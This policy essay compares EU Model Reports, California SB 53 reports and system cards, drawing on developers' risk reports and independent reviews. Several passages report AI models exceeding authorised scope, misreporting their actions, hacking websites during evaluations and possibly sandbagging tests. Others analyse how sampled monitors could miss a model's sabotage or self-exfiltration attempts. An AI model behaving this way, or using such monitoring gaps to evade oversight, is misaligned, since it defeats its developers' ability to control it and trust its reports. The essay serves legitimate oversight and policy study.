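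Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company also changed its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one. The Code would not have revealed the problem sooner, because a developer can report only the limits it knows about. But under the Code, a discovery like this would likely be a reason to update the Model Report.

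Companies can also overstate how well they have tested a safeguard. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which sets out the risk argument for Claude Mythos Preview, three days after publication. The company clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

The Code requires developers to set a "Security Goal" that names the kinds of attacker they are protecting against, including insiders. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of everything the model does in internal use. These measures are useful, but the list does not show whether they are meant to stop a disloyal employee or a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on protecting model weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy the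 model. The Code does not require a Security Goal for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little.

Developers' public plans tend to cover safeguards more than model abilities. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with target dates and explains when it misses them. In May 2026 it moved the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September because it preferred to use the resources for more general improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. Readers can use these entries to check whether the company's safeguards are keeping pace with its models.

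The Model Report must also describe how the developer expects to make its models more capable, which is commercially sensitive information. OpenAI has published some of this information after the fact. It paused certain training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It also held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions until it had set stricter security requirements, and restarted one large run on 28 August. The AI Office should get such information before a new version arrives, when it can still ask whether the planned safeguards will be enough.

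Measure 7.5 probably goes furthest beyond existing practice. One of the Code's examples is a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to read, which closely matches OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Other examples include a new design that makes training much more efficient and a technique for spreading training across many sites. Either could help other developers build dangerous models more cheaply or without being noticed, and a company has strong commercial reasons to keep both secret.

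### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Anthropic comes closest to publishing the full argument that Measure 7.2 requires. Its framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has rules on the timing, contents and review of regular risk reports. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that earlier versions relied more on fixed levels of ability, each with the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable. The current version has fewer fixed rules, so more depends on the quality of the argument in each report. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the February report's section on automated research.

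The August edition has 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July. It addresses three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. It does not treat cyberattacks as a core danger, so it would need additions to serve as a Model Report. The argument on misalignment is the most formal of the three, and Mowshowitz goes through it claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

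Anthropic concludes that the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models is low. It worries that a model with access to an organisation's systems could use that access to make a later disaster more likely. The company lists eight ways this could happen. For instance, a model might sabotage safety research, hide flaws in code, corrupt the training data of its successors or copy itself to outside computers.

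The argument then divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. The risk from each is the product of three factors:

> risk = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that Anthropic fails to prevent

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as a matter of accounting but doubts that anyone can measure its factors. Anthropic mostly rates them in words such as "low" and "very low".

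The most important evidence is about what Anthropic calls covert capabilities, meaning a model's ability to get around the company's oversight without being noticed. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave. Anthropic has seen no catastrophic sabotage, which is good evidence that there is none if the models cannot hide it. The tests are weaker evidence if a model recognised them and deliberately did badly.

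Anthropic also relies on monitoring. It argues that a misaligned model would have to make several attempts to do serious harm, and that it would probably be caught at least once. One of Anthropic's monitors checks a 25% sample of potentially harmful actions in the most common coding tools. If it recognised every attempt in its sample, it would have a 94% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. A second stage filters out false alarms, but in two of the cases Anthropic reports, it also discarded most of the real alarms. If it discarded half of them, the chance would drop to 74%.

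The true odds may be better, because another monitor covers much of the same activity without sampling. They could also be far worse, because the calculation assumes that the model doesn't know where the gaps are. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough understanding of its situation could in principle predict some of them. Mowshowitz adds that in one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old tests after the events at OpenAI.

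The safety margin is harder to find. Anthropic writes that its arguments would probably still support a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. That looks like a margin of one step, though its size is unclear because the scale has no strict definitions, and Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium". Anthropic also separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. On that reading, the argument supports only "low", so choosing that rating adds no margin.

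Anthropic is more open about how the argument could fail. It concedes that if models did have strong covert capabilities, many of its other claims would fail too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has some broad, unknown misalignment, and that half of the resulting harm would get past Anthropic's defences. The expected harm is then 0.5% of the full harm. If models can hide what they do, both figures could be much higher, say 10% and 90%, which would make the expected harm 9%. A 5% chance that Anthropic is wrong about covert capabilities would therefore raise the overall estimate from 0.5% to about 0.9%.

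To meet Measure 7.2 fully, a developer would need to turn this concession into an observable condition. For example, it might say that the case no longer holds once a model can solve a certain share of difficult problems without written reasoning.

Anthropic also describes how it decides to start using a model internally, before any release. This review is much shorter than the one before a public launch and consists mostly of discussions among senior people. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. For an unreleased model known only as Model 2, the company began with limited use where it had better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but suggests that widespread internal use may be the most dangerous stage, in which case the main review should come before it.

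### Models that stay unreleased

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

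OpenAI's decision is what Measure 4.2 requires of a signatory when a risk is unacceptable, but the public explanation is thin. A model that is "worse than its predecessor" could still be acceptable if it is only slightly worse and the predecessor was very safe. Readers do not know the scores, or how much worse OpenAI would have tolerated.

Neither law required OpenAI to publish more, because both reports are due only when a developer releases a model. Officials may know more than the public. OpenAI's Model Report for GPT-6 Astra should have described the company's plans for the following six months, which would include a version due in October. Signatories to the Code also commit to keeping track of key decisions and explaining them to the AI Office on request. In California, OpenAI's confidential summaries to OES would cover the model if the company assessed catastrophic risks from using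 it internally.

California's incident rules probably don't fill the gap. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Bad results in OpenAI's own evaluations therefore usually wouldn't count.

More is publicly known about Anthropic's Model 2. The August report disclosed that the model existed and was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not intend to release it. On a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's own research, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff. Even so, Mowshowitz could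 only guess whether the company held Model 2 back because it was too specialised or too dangerous.

Records of rejected models would help readers judge the released ones. GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the two evaluations would show roughly where OpenAI sets its threshold for release, which scores from successful models alone cannot show. Readers also need to know how many versions a developer tried. If an unsafe model had a 10% chance of passing a set of tests by luck, a developer that tested seven such versions would have a 52% chance of seeing at least one pass. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with GPT-6.2, but a report that covered only the successful version would not reveal it if it had.

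The Model Report for GPT-6.2 could supply part of the missing record. Signatories must consider relevant information about similar models when they identify risks, and must compare evaluation scores across versions of the same model. If GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 came from the same large pre-training run, the AI Office would have good grounds to request both sets of scores.

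## What is published and what only regulators see

For a model that both EU and California law cover, the EU's AI Office receives far more information than anyone else outside the company. The public gets the few items that California requires, plus whatever the developer chooses to put in its system card. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) gets nothing beyond this about models on sale, but it may learn about the risks of an internal model before anyone else outside the company.

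The table assumes a large company that has signed the Code.

| Information | Public | AI Office | OES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Required by SB 53, with redactions | Unredacted | Same as the public |
| Results of tests for severe risks | Summary under SB 53; more if the developer chooses | All relevant results | Same as the public |
| Samples of the model's answers | Only if the developer chooses | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation | Same as the public |
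| Plans for the next six months | Only if the developer chooses | High-level description | Same as the public |
| Risks from internal use | General approach, in the framework | General approach; more in the Model Report if the model goes on sale | Regular confidential summaries |

### What the AI Office receives

Under Measure 7.7 of the Code, a signatory can give the AI Office its Model Report through a public link or a secure channel that the Office specifies. The Code allows only redactions required by national security laws. These can include American laws, because the Code covers any "to which Signatories are subject". If a US government laboratory helped with a test and classified part of the result, the company could leave that part out, but it could not omit a training method just to keep it from competitors. When the company updates the report, it must give the Office the new version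 within five business days of approving it internally.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to respect the confidentiality of the information it receives. The rule protects the developer but does not stop it from publishing. A company could put its entire Model Report on its website and send the Office the link.

Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment, the safeguards and the security measures at a high level. The signatory may remove anything that would, if published, weaken those protections or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the measure does not require the signatory to mark or explain what it removed. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to,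 or safer than, an earlier one.

The Code does not specify who decides whether a summary is necessary, so the signatory decides first. The signatory could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that nobody else needs to assess the risks. That reading would leave the measure with almost no effect. Samwald and colleagues ask for every measure to be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

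A better test for publishing a finding is whether someone outside the company could use it to reduce a risk. Suppose a bank builds a customer service agent on a model that obeys one in 50 malicious instructions hidden in emails. If the bank knows this, it can keep the agent away from customers' accounts, which the AI Office might be unable to do even if it had the same figure.

### The search for a published summary

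A brief search in early December 2026 found no document that a developer had labelled a summary of its Model Report. The closest was Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. These subjects overlap heavily with the Code's four named risks. The introduction also uses the AI Act's term "high-impact capabilities".

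The report is more detailed than the matching model card, as is usual at Google DeepMind. The company may have written it with the EU in mind, or it may simply have been following its own framework. It presents the document as a report under that framework, which it first published in May 2024, more than a year before the Code.

Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the Code. That explanation covers the company's general practices, so it is not a summary of its report on one model. Anthropic's September system card comes closer, because it names the Code and describes results and safeguards. Measure 10.2 does not require a separate document or a particular title, so a company could treat its system card as the summary.

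The failed search is poor evidence that no summaries exist. The AI Act also requires public summaries of training data, and those are hard to find too. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from AIAL, a Dublin laboratory that studies AI accountability, reports that ordinary searches often failed. The researchers found some pages, including those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral, more or less by accident. Summaries of Model Reports could be just as hard to find. A company might also have decided, rightly or wrongly, that it did not need to publish one.

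The search suggests that no company has yet published a document that an ordinary reader would recognise as the summary described in Measure 10.2. A company that regards its system card as that summary could fix this by adding a sentence to the card that says so.

### Redactions in California

Everything in an SB 53 transparency report is public unless the developer redacts it. The act, in AGORA's copy, allows redactions necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

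A proper redaction might therefore carry a note such as "We have removed the names of two suppliers whose checks the model evaded, to protect public safety." The reader would learn that suppliers' checks had a problem, but not how to exploit it.

This rule affects transparency reports less than it appears to, because they need only contain summaries. A company can leave the suppliers out of the summary, and then it has nothing to redact or explain. The rule matters more for frameworks, which large developers must publish in full.

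SB 53 also gives officials no express right to see redacted text. SB 1047, its vetoed predecessor, would have let the state's attorney general request unredacted copies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. Under SB 53, the stored unredacted copy would probably matter most in a lawsuit, for example over whether a published statement was misleading.

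Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, disliked even having to justify redactions. They wanted the law to exempt from disclosure anything containing trade secrets or other confidential information. That would have saved companies some work, but readers could not have told whether missing information was confidential or the company had never run the test.

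### Internal use and the confidential channel

Developers often use a model internally for weeks or months before they sell it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the most serious risks may appear in this period, while transparency reports cover only released models. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to OES in writing.

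OES must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which journalists and others use to obtain state documents. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated report each year on critical safety incidents, but SB 53 does not require one on internal use. The act expressly allows officials to pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. The act also does not specify what OES should do if a summary is alarming.

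The bill originally required developers to publish more. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described it as a first-in-the-nation transparency requirement, with public disclosure by the largest companies. The required public disclosures then included risk assessments of internal models. By the 5 September version, legislators had replaced these assessments with the confidential summaries. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

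The committee lists this change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also describes the law as weakened after tech industry lobbying. Neither source identifies who asked for this change.

The three business groups still objected to the confidential summaries, calling the three-month schedule unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them. They also said the Governor's working group on frontier AI had warned against this level of disclosure, but the passage they quoted does not really support that. In it, the working group advises that general details about risks can be public, and that specific vulnerabilities need careful disclosure, with advance notice to those who can fix them. Sending a confidential summary to one agency is compatible with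 that advice.

Their concern about OES's security is more serious. A collection of every large developer's assessments would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. A theft would do more damage if the summaries were detailed, so companies have a reason to keep them short, which makes them less useful to OES.

The Code covers internal use more broadly in some respects. Its glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, and a framework must consider models the company is developing or using as well as those it sells. A signatory must also run lighter tests at suitable points throughout a model's life. These duties cover all systemic risks, including manipulation, whereas the OES summaries cover only catastrophic risk as California defines it.

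The Model Report is due only at launch, so the AI Office may not learn that a company has been using a model internally for months until then. If the company never releases the model, the Office may have to ask the company for its records, and the EU AI Act may not cover the model at all.

California's OES can receive information about a model before the EU's AI Office does, but not reliably. Suppose a company sends its summaries to OES at the end of each quarter and launches a model on 20 May. If it began using the model internally on 1 February and assessed the risks promptly, OES could receive the summary on 31 March, 50 days before the launch. If it began on 5 April, the summary might not arrive until 30 June, 41 days after the launch. By then the AI Office would have the full Model Report, even if the company had used the extra 15 business days. Such a short period of internal use is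 quite plausible, since Anthropic released one version of Mythos in September 2026 and the next in November.

State officials now want to go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, recommends independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. It also calls for transparency into automated AI research, much of which companies do internally with models that nobody else can use. If legislators turn these recommendations into law, they will again have to decide, as in September 2025, how much of this information the public should see.

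### One biological-weapons test in every channel

Suppose a large signatory tests whether its new model can help people with basic laboratory training plan the production of a known pathogen. It divides 60 people into three groups of 20. One group uses only the internet, another also has the model without safeguards, and the third has the model with safeguards. Graders compare each person's written plan with a confidential list of critical steps. On average, people get 38% of the steps right with only the internet, 61% with the model without safeguards, and 40% with the model with safeguards. In one transcript, the model without safeguards suggests a way to avoid the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders.

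The AI Office receives nearly everything, including the transcript about DNA suppliers, because it materially helps explain the risk. The company cannot redact the dangerous parts unless a national security law requires it. A report like this should go through the secure channel.

If the company decides that a public summary is necessary under Measure 10.2, it might write:

> People who used the model without safeguards made better plans than people who used only the internet. With our safeguards in place, almost all of this advantage disappeared.

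The developer could leave out the suppliers, because publishing the trick would help people evade a protection. If it decided that no summary was necessary, the Code would not require it to publish even these two sentences.

The company's SB 53 report could be about as short:

> We assessed whether the model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Without safeguards it gave meaningful help, so we applied the protections our framework requires. An outside laboratory checked the scoring.

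The report does not disclose that the model found a way round suppliers' checks. If the company had written a fuller account and redacted that part, it would have had to describe the redaction and give its reason. The fuller report would look more alarming, even though the company had been more open.

OES would receive nothing extra about the danger from customers. But suppose 30 of the company's researchers had used the unrestricted model for two months before launch. If the company assessed whether one of them could misuse it to cause a catastrophe, it would send OES a summary. The company might cite the biology test as evidence in that summary, which the public would have no right to see.

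A system card could contain anything from a single sentence to most of the Model Report. The company might sensibly publish the three averages, the group sizes, the participants' training and the spread of their scores, but withhold the list of steps and the transcripts. The published details would not help an attacker, but they would let an outsider check the reassuring claim about safeguards.

That claim is in fact shaky. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the approximate 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is:

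> 1.96 × 20 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 12 points

The protected model's measured advantage over the internet is 2 points, but its true advantage could be as high as 14, more than half of the 23-point advantage measured without safeguards. Neither the Measure 10.2 summary nor the SB 53 report indicates this. The AI Office could spot it if the company included the spread of scores or the Office asked for it.

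### The case for publication

In passages that the Assembly committee quotes, the Governor's working group compared AI developers to the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was dangerous and hid this. AI companies likewise have the most complete information about their models' risks, and the working group wanted policymakers and external experts to have access to that information.

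The comparison with tobacco companies is a good argument against letting AI companies keep safety information to themselves, but it is less clear that the public needs to see it. A health regulator with full access to the tobacco research might have acted decades earlier, even if the research had stayed confidential. The case for publication therefore depends on what the public can do with the information that a regulator cannot or will not do.

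One reason to publish safety reports is that outsiders can find what the reports miss, as SecureBio did when it reran OpenAI's virology test in a different format. A regulator could in theory have done the same, but only if someone there with the right expertise had taken an interest in that test. Publication makes it more likely that such a person will see the result.

Public evidence can also inform governments that have no access to the confidential reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too soon and leaving society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, and it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Legislators there can learn from California's transparency reports, but they have no right to read what companies send to OES.

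In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A shared requirement removes some of that pressure. It could also make comparisons between models fairer. The committee observed that differences in the detail of model cards can make some models look safer than they are. For example, a company that discloses ten problems may look worse than one that discloses none. SB 53's requirements are too loose to correct much of this.

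### The case for confidentiality

The strongest reason for secrecy is that some details are dangerous. For example, a transcript that explains how to evade DNA suppliers' checks should not be public, but a regulator may have to read it to judge the risk. A confidential channel lets the regulator see material that a company could not responsibly publish.

A Model Report can also contain commercial secrets, such as plans and new techniques, and commercial reasons for secrecy can be hard to separate from safety reasons. For example, Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November 2026 assessment because it could help other developers advance faster. The business groups' demand to exempt all proprietary information would have left that distinction entirely to the companies.

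Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, and the Code encourages this in small ways. It specifies that the AI Office will understand information about future plans as subject to change, so a company can admit that its next model may be much better at hacking without committing itself to anything. It also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. If the same admissions were public, competitors could use them in sales pitches and plaintiffs could use them in lawsuits.

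This effect may not be large. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published unfavourable findings about their own models, so publicity does not prevent candour. Companies also have reason to be careful with the AI Office, which can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. While Model Reports stay confidential, only the developers and the AI Office can compare one with the same model's system card to see which is more candid.

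In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes publishing developers' choices instead of their secrets. A public taxonomy would show what each developer means by "safe", what it accepts as a conclusive evaluation and when it stops testing. Developers could still choose differently. In the biology example, the company might disclose that it planned to stop after 60 participants and would accept an advantage of up to five points with safeguards on. Readers could then object that 60 people were too few to detect a five-point difference reliably.

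Martino Lena argues that nothing requires developers to disclose these choices as decisions. This is only partly true for signatories, who must justify to the AI Office their criteria for acceptable risk and, if asked, their choice of methods. The taxonomy would therefore be most useful to the public, which has no right to those explanations.

Much of the information an outsider needs to check a test is neither dangerous nor commercially valuable. A company can publish its sample sizes, margins of error, danger thresholds and reasons for stopping while still protecting its task lists, transcripts, security arrangements and training methods. The working group's distinction between general details and specific vulnerabilities supports the same approach.

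## Who checks the reports

Developers write all three kinds of report about their own products. The Code also requires signatories to bring in outside testers, while SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how much outsiders were involved. Officials can investigate under both EU and California law, but the EU's AI Office has much stronger powers than any California authority.

### The duty to use external evaluators

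Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip external testing for a given risk if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. A signatory that cannot find qualified evaluators is also exempt, provided it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the lack of external testing when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, so it should leave a wider safety margin.

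To qualify, evaluators must know the risk well, have experience of testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. Many organisations can test a model's hacking skills, but far fewer can test whether it would help someone build a radiological weapon. For some risks, developers could therefore end up routinely using the exception for those who search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one.

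Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report to include any available reports from these evaluators and to explain why the signatory chose them. If nobody outside the company tested the model, the signatory must show which exception applied. The requirement covers only available reports, so if an evaluator gives feedback in a meeting and never writes it up, the AI Office has just the developer's account.

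A large developer's SB 53 report must state how far third parties were involved, but a developer that involved none can comply by saying so. The developer's public framework must also describe its approach to using third parties, so a company that promised outside tests in that framework and then skipped them could be in breach.

The Code's external evaluators test the model, but they don't have to read the developer's argument for release or check its report against internal records. METR has done both at Anthropic under a voluntary arrangement.

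### METR's reviews of Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some safety-relevant information would help attackers or competitors if it were public, so the company lets outsiders see it and publish their own conclusions. METR gets "employee-like access". SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators, and in October Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, so they can't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

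METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports by then. In May 2026 it agreed with the February report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, but it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the February report.

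A company could truthfully describe that review in an SB 53 report by writing that an external evaluator examined its assessment and agreed with the conclusion, but this would leave out METR's main criticism.

The August report has had two reviews, on different terms. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. The veto still matters because readers might never have learnt that the review existed if Anthropic had used it. The report itself also contains a two-page review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, which is not an external review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

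The terms for the second review were better. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

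METR had unusually deep access in some areas. It saw training compute figures, results for unreleased models and the company's forecasts of a future model's performance, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The work relied on records and interviews, which made it more like a financial audit than the model testing described in Appendix 3.5.

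It led to two documents, both published on 5 November. The first is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could make that second point because it had read the private version of the risk report. According to Brinsa, the public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

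The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. Anthropic's public sentence was not false, and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But only the public version would have led a reader to think the threshold was comfortably far off. Even an expert outsider could not have found this problem from the published report alone.

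The second document is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up.

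The published part of the case rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models or statistical method. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress.

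On this evidence alone, a sceptical reader could reasonably believe that the acceleration was modest. METR had more evidence, but Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold secrets that might help its rivals speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

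Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If its methods for speeding up research are effective, publishing them would also speed up everyone else's research, which is the danger being assessed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and suggested that Congress should obtain the full version. Letting an official body read the evidence without publishing it would be better than either disclosing everything or trusting METR blindly. The AI Office is the obvious candidate for a model sold in the EU.

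METR's published conclusions were still useful to outsiders. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared the findings with Anthropic's framework, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's work may have prompted the change, though Anthropic could have reached the same view from its own data.

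### What officials can do

| Power | AI Office and European Commission | California Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain documents | Formal requests under Article 91 of the AI Act | Subpoenas, under general powers of investigation |
| Test the model | Article 92, through a programming interface or by other means, including source code | No express power in SB 53 |
| Require changes | Article 93, up to withdrawing the model from the market | Through a court |
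| Financial penalty | Up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| False information | Fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to a formal request | Penalty for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework |

The EU's AI Office calls compliance dialogues its first tool, and the AI Act lets it hold a structured dialogue with a developer before it sends a formal request. If documents don't settle the matter, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model after the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, alerts it to a systemic risk. The only known formal step so far is the round of information requests the Office sent on 24 August 2026.

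The maximum EU fine is 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount, so signing the Code may reduce a fine.

The fine for misleading information applies to replies to formal requests, but a signatory sends its Model Report without such a request. A misleading Model Report would therefore probably lead to a fine only as evidence of another breach, such as failing to assess risks under Article 55. If the AI Office doubted statements in a report, it could formally ask the developer to confirm them, and the fine would then apply to a misleading reply.

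In California, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. A large developer can be liable for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework or making a materially false or misleading statement. A court sets the penalty according to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion brings in that much in about 26 minutes. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a public finding that a company had misled people about catastrophic risk might cost it more in lost customers than the penalty.

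SB 53's ban on misleading statements has a good-faith exception, so the Attorney General needs to learn what the company knew. The law provides few ways to find this out before a dispute begins. One is its protection for employees who work on severe risks and report them to the authorities. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns inside the company.

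The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and other researchers, describes the idea behind SB 53 as a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose their evidence, and government bodies verify what they say. The statute provides much more for the companies' role than for government verification. OES receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks, but SB 53 gives it no express right to test a model or see the evidence behind a summary. The Carnegie report concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

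Money and legal powers will not be enough, because few people can do this work. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group has since joined OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. A government that cannot match the companies' pay will probably keep losing evaluators to the companies they are supposed to check.

### A complaint and a lawsuit

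The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, Fortune reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, for models with that rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

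OpenAI replied that it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that had both High cybersecurity ability and the ability to work autonomously over long periods. Its tests, which measured long-term autonomy indirectly, had shown no sign of it. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it.

The dispute was about how to read a sentence OpenAI wrote. A company accused of breaking its framework can argue for a narrower reading, and vaguer wording makes that argument stronger. The good-faith exception might not protect the company, because it covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework. But a court would first have to decide what the framework required.

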